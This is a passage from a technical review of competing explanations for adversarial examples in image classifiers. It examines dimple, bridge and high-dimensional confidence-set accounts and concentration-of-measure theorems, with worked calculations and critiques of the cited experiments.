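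The curvature measurements fit the dimple account less well. At the bottom of a dimple, the boundary has positive curvature because it bends round the image above it, but the average curvature near clean images tends to be negative. This result does not refute the account, because the average covers thousands of directions that lead off the image surface, and the account includes little about how the boundary bends in those directions.

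Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary turn more sharply between them. Paiton and colleagues found that it moves the boundary further from clean images, as deeper dimples would, but also makes it flatter. Both could be right if the dimples became wider as well as deeper, or if the sharp turns lay away from the points that Paiton and colleagues measured. Measuring curvature separately along the image surface and away from it would help settle the question.

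### Bridges between separate groups

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that adversarial examples lie on uncertain "bridges" that the classifier forms and that keep each class path-connected. The hypothesis builds on Fan and Yezzi's earlier suggestion about arbitrary bridges.

If targeted adversarial examples lie on bridges between clean images of the target class, then a revolver image altered to be classified as a golf ball should be connected to clean golf ball images at both ends of its bridge by a path inside the golf ball region. The path need not be straight, and the region's boundary should be close on both sides wherever the bridge is narrow. Adversarial examples should also be rarer when there are fewer outlying clean images to connect.

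Li and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained ten small classifiers from different random starting weights, for 25 passes through the training images.
2. They picked out the training images that all ten classifiers always got wrong, which they called "illusive" samples.
3. They trained a deeper classifier on the full training set, another on the set without the illusive images, and a third on a set from which they had removed the same number of images at random.
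4. They attacked all three classifiers and compared their accuracy.

The classifier trained without the illusive images was more accurate than the others on adversarial examples, but slightly less accurate on clean test images. The comparison with random removal rules out the smaller training set as the explanation. Li and colleagues plot the improvement as curves but do not give a number for it in their discussion.

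The test used one image collection and one classifier for each training set, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain. The main attack, the fast gradient sign method, is weak and untargeted. The researchers chose a weak attack because a strong one might have fooled every classifier and hidden any difference between them. They call the result an indirect verification, since they did not locate a bridge or show that any adversarial example lies on one. An image that ten small classifiers get wrong may be mislabelled or hard to recognise, rather than isolated from the rest of its class.

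Boundary tilting could explain the same result without any bridges. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on pictures whose left half was noise and whose right half was either black or white, except for 5% that they had replaced with pure noise. When they let the classifier get some of the noise pictures wrong, its boundary was within 3° of the ideal one. When they made it fit every picture, the boundary tilted by 87° and tiny changes could fool it. The classifier's two regions were half-spaces, so neither had separate pieces to connect. Removing images that are hard to fit could therefore make a network more robust just by reducing the tilt.

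Li and colleagues also found that MNIST classifiers became easier to fool as the number of digit classes rose from two to ten, even with the same total number of training images. They had expected this because more connected regions have to intertwine in the same space. But more labels also mean more boundaries near each image, whether or not any region contains a bridge.

The boundary lies close to clean images in 50 directions, which fits poorly with the bridges account. If adversarial examples occur only on bridges, bridges must pass near almost every clean image, and on many sides. A region that close to so many images would not much resemble a bridge between a few outlying groups. A more direct test would compare networks that have to connect their label regions against networks that don't have to. Li and colleagues tried to build the second kind by allowing several clusters for each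 class, but the classifier put almost all the images of a class into the same cluster.

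## How close every region comes to every image

A path from the altered revolver to a clean golf ball does not explain why the golf-ball region comes so close to a photograph of a revolver, or why a small change to that photograph can usually produce another target label, such as "puma".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network's confidence set for a label, which they call its perceptual manifold, extends through nearly all the dimensions of image space, so part of it lies close to any image. Photographs that people would give the same label vary in far fewer dimensions. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, they call the mismatch between the network's set and the human one exponential, and they predict that networks cannot become robust until it shrinks.

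### Climbing from noise into the confidence set

They collect samples of a confidence set as follows:

1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the label's probability, which is the direction in which it rises fastest.
3. Take a step in that direction and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches the threshold, which is 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet.

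The experiments used up to a million samples per label. The search needed momentum or added randomness for some networks, and it never succeeded for two combinations of network and label.

They then estimate the dimension of the cloud of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along the cloud's principal directions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

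If the cloud has equal variance in k directions and none in the others, its participation ratio is k. Large variances dominate the ratio, so a cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others has a ratio of only 3.9.

The other measure, two nearest neighbours, compares each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the second is more than twice as far as the nearest with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is a half on a line, a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the values for confidence sets are lower bounds.

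Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio of about 10 and a neighbour estimate of about 24. The confidence sets of a standard network have a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, photographs of one class measure about 20, while the confidence sets of a standard ResNet-50 measure over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

Salvatore and colleagues found a similar mismatch in CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a written description. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both looked like static. The random string's set also had a high dimension, although no photograph corresponds to the string.

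### The distance to an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with closeness, they model the confidence set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. Its centre is a random point in the pixel cube. They estimate its expected squared distance from another random point as

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})².

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term covers the remaining directions, in which the point may still lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-lengths r₁ to r_d.

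The formula needs a value for R as well as for d. Suppose the set has the same variance along each of its own directions as random noise, which is 1/12. A filled ellipsoid has variance r²/(d + 2) along an axis of half-length r, so R is √((d + 2)/12). For CIFAR-10 this gives:

- with d = 20, R is 1.35 and the squared distance is 508.7 + 0.2, or about 509;
- with d = 3,060, R is 16.0 and the squared distance is 2 + 43.7, or about 46.

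The distance falls from 22.6 to 6.8 for the larger set, but the usual limit of 8 grey levels allows a move of only 1.74, about a quarter of the remaining 6.8.

At high dimension, the result depends almost entirely on R. Raising R from 16.0 to 19.3 reduces the squared distance from 46 to 13. Moving the ellipsoid's centre to the middle of the cube reduces it to about 2, because a random point is typically 16 units from the middle. High dimension allows a set to be close to every image, but whether it is depends on the set's extent and position.

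### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions of their account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still labels correctly under attack, should have confidence sets of lower dimension, and those sets should lie further from random images. They took each network's robust accuracy from a public leaderboard.

Both predictions held. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell from nearly 3,072 to about 250, which is still about 25 times the value for natural images. The squared distance from a noise image to the sample the search reached rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images to the "truck" set were only slightly smaller than distances from noise. Dimension also fell and distance also rose with robustness across ImageNet networks.

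The most robust networks also produced a few samples that people can recognise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals, and the participation ratios for these labels were 140, 133 and 80.

The distances show that the ellipsoid is only a rough model. Its formula gives at most D/6, or 512, so it cannot produce the measured 600. The measured values are upper bounds, since the search may miss a nearer point, and the samples also tend towards extreme pixel values.

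The two estimates of dimension also disagree in places. The most robust networks average about 150 on the neighbour estimate, but Salvatore and colleagues report 2,138 for "dog" in the network with 71% robust accuracy, which alone would raise an average over ten labels above 200.

### How much of the spread comes from the starting noise

In the strict mathematical sense, these confidence sets all have the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network. This is because a set with a strict threshold, like a label region, contains a small ball around each of its points. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts.

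A search from noise stops as soon as the probability reaches the threshold. In a standard network this happens almost at once, since the measured distances are near zero, so each sample is nearly the noise image from which it began. We can calculate what untouched noise would score. Noise has equal variance in all D directions, but estimates from N samples scatter around that value, which lowers the measured ratio from D to about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, the comparison is:

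| Images | Pixel values | Standard network's confidence set | Untouched noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 3,063 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 130,800 |

The main figures are thus almost exactly what the starting noise alone would give. Two other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are consistent with this. The samples' variances cluster around 0.1 in nearly every direction, compared with 0.083 for noise, and their patterns are equally strong at every scale, as in white noise.

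The finding is still informative, because if the search hardly has to move, the confidence set for "truck" passes close to almost every noise image. But the high dimension is then a consequence of that closeness, so it cannot also explain it. The second prediction is also partly automatic, because samples that barely move must keep the noise's spread.

A high dimension doesn't guarantee closeness either. Suppose a classifier gives one label to every picture whose average pixel value is above 0.68. The search reaches that label's region by brightening all the pixels, and the samples still spread in nearly all 3,072 directions. But typical noise averages 0.5, so it is about 10 units from the region. Getting there takes a change of about 46 grey levels at every value, so noise is safe from attack in this classifier.

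The comparison with natural images as starting points partly answers the objection, because it shows that natural images are also close to the region, at least for "truck". It does not show what dimension the samples would have if the search began from natural images.

### Slices through photographs

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had measured the same kind of set without relying on the spread of samples. They chose a training image from another class and a random flat slice of k dimensions through it. They searched only within that slice for an input with a high probability of the target label, and repeated this for different values of k.

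Two flat spaces in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, as a line and a plane do in ordinary space. So if slices of k dimensions are just large enough to reach a probability of 50%, the set has an effective dimension of D − k. For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every label, so all ten sets had effective dimensions above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072. Fort and colleagues report that drawing the starting images from other distributions made no difference.

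The high figure therefore does not depend on starting from noise. But this measure also mixes size with closeness, because it depends on how large the set appears from the starting image. A ball of radius r whose centre is a distance ℓ away has an effective dimension of about D·r²/ℓ². In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 5 has an effective dimension of 768 when its centre is 10 units away, and the same ball has one of 2,953 when its centre is 5.1 units away. For an effective dimension of 3,000, the distance from the starting image to the ball's surface would have to be about 1.2% of the radius.

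Fort and colleagues also found that the effective dimension grew with the number of training images. They suggest that more images may let a network connect previously separate parts of a confidence set. They did not look for paths, so this remains a hypothesis.

Fort and colleagues put the participation ratio of a CIFAR-10 class at about 260, while Salvatore and colleagues give 10. The 260 is hard to accept because Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, so the ratio cannot exceed 98/0.9², or 121. If the 260 were right, the most robust networks, which measure 250, would already match natural images, which would undercut the comparison between them.

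### Whether a lower dimension makes a network robust

Adversarial training could independently lower the dimension of the confidence sets and make a network robust, so the correlation across the 18 networks does not show that lowering the dimension would itself make a network robust. None of the networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional sets, so nobody has yet tested the effect of changing the dimension deliberately.

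Changing a network's confidence can alter the confidence set without affecting robustness. If we double all of the network's scores, every input, altered or not, keeps its label, so robust accuracy stays the same. But the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. With two labels, a probability of 0.9 requires a lead of 2.2 in the scores before doubling, and an original lead of 1.1 is enough afterwards. The confidence set therefore grows, and the search from noise will reach it sooner.

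A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 affects the comparison because it is stricter for robust networks, which are less confident on clean images. Setting each network's threshold relative to its own confidence on clean images would remove this difference.

Robustness can also improve substantially while the dimension stays high. One of the 18 networks has a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios range from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and its samples look like noise. This is evidence against a strict version of the claim that robustness needs low-dimensional sets, though the network is still far from fully robust.

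In the earlier slice measurements, by contrast, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional confidence sets were more resistant to random noise and common image corruptions. They did not test adversarial attacks in that comparison, and their threshold was 50%, so the two results can both be right. Still, their findings show that a larger confidence set does not make a network more fragile in every respect.

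Results from networks trained on random labels are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Fort and colleagues found that such training lowers the effective dimension, but in *Multi-attacks*, Fort found that it made a CIFAR-10 network easier to attack with a perturbation of a given size. Results from averaging several networks fit the hypothesis better, since averaging lowered the effective dimension and made attacks on many images at once less successful.

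### Closeness that follows from geometry alone

Several older theorems show that regions of any shape in high-dimensional spaces must lie close to most points. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that almost all of a high-dimensional space tends to lie near the edge of any sizeable region in it.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network had to classify points by which sphere they came from. It made no errors on 20 million random points, but the researchers could still find errors by searching. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

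"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The average distance is largest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points lie.

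For images in the pixel cube, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a similar inequality. If a region fills a share Φ(α) of the cube, the points within a distance ε of it fill a share of at least

Φ(α + √(2π)·ε).

If each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels had an equal share of the cube, α would be −1.28, and each region would lie within 1.44 units of at least 99% of the cube. That distance is shorter than the 1.74 units an image moves when every value changes by 8 grey levels, though a 1.44-unit change may exceed 8 levels at some values. So for noise images, an ordinary volume is enough to bring every region close to nearly every point, whether the region is one half-space or countless fragments.

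Photographs could all lie in the remaining 1%, because they fill a negligible share of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues deal with this by limiting how concentrated a class may be. Let U be the highest density of the class, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the cube. If the classifier assigns that class at most half the cube, then a random image of the class is misclassified or within ε of another label with a probability of at least

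1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99.9%. But if the images of a class filled a box covering half the range of each of the 3,072 values, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4. The typical distance between two random points is not much larger, at 22.6. Real photographs are probably far more concentrated than the images in this box.

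*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the theorem and makes the same condition explicit: if U stays bounded, adversarial examples become unavoidable as the number of dimensions grows. In the box example, however, U doubles with each added dimension. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, more than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

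Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the condition on density with the assumption that a smooth function generates the images from a short list of normally distributed numbers. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, and changing the list by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L, then at least 83% of images are within 2L of an image with another label.

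For CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100 numbers as input, the bound implies that a quarter of images have another label within 10% of the image's length. Changes of about 0.02% of that length could fool two ordinary networks, and changes of 0.2% could fool an adversarially trained one. Under these assumptions, the bound therefore allows networks about 50 times more robust than the adversarially trained one.

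Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies 6.59 units from the average digit. The mistakes of an actual network with 0.7% error were only 1.3 units away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

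Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also compare broken-up label regions with connected ones in the space of 100-number lists. If two labels alternate in a checkerboard of cells of width 1, at least 99.4% of points are within 0.05 of the other label. With a single flat boundary through the middle, only 4% are that close. Broken-up regions can therefore make a classifier much more vulnerable than the theorem requires. But a vulnerable classifier need not have broken-up regions, as the linear classifiers in earlier sections show.

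### Many regions around one image, or one region met many times

*Multi-attacks* estimates that there are about 10¹⁰⁰ or more regions around each image, which appears to support the view that label regions are broken up. Fort searched for one perturbation that would change the labels of many images at once, each to its own chosen label. On ResNet-50 with 1,000 labels, a single perturbation succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. The perturbations were larger than the usual 8 grey levels, and images of pure noise were about as easy to move to chosen labels as real ones.

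The estimate comes from a probability argument. Suppose each image has N small cells around it, each randomly assigned one of 1000 labels, and a perturbation moves every image into one of its cells. The chance that n images all land on their chosen labels is 1/1000ⁿ. N has to be about 1000ⁿ for some perturbation to succeed, which is 10³⁰⁰ for 100 images.

But the same success is possible with far fewer regions. Suppose the scores were exactly linear around each image, so that each image had only 1,000 convex regions near it. To give one image its chosen label, the perturbation must then satisfy 999 linear conditions, one for each other label. The perturbation has 150,528 adjustable values, enough to satisfy the conditions for 150 images at once if the gradients at different images are independent. The probability argument would imply 10⁴⁵⁰ regions around each of those images.

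This linear account cannot be the whole explanation. It predicts that the number of images grows with the number of pixel values, but Fort found that it grew only with the logarithm of the resolution. He also found single directions along which the label changes five or more times. A few convex regions could produce this only if the chosen labels happened to lie in the right order. Still, the linear case shows that the success of a multi-attack does not measure how many separate regions exist.

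Regions that look separate in a flat slice of image space may be parts of one region, just as a flat cut through both arms of a horseshoe shows two pieces of one object. Fort chose two perturbations that span a plane through a picture of a biplane, and adjusted them until the network's labels spelled out "AGI" in that plane. The network labels the letters "laptop" and most of the background "daisy". Within the plane, no path joins the A to the G without crossing another label. But image space has many more dimensions, so a path that leaves the plane may still connect them.

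The paths in the earlier experiments did this when they went round an obstacle on the straight line. Fort's study also contains a long unbroken stretch of a single label. He adjusted one perturbation so that adding any whole multiple of it from 1 to 60 to a picture of a bird would produce the label "nematode", and the label also held between those multiples and up to about 160. Running the midpoint search from the earlier path experiments from one letter to another would directly test whether the letters belong to the same piece of the "laptop" region.
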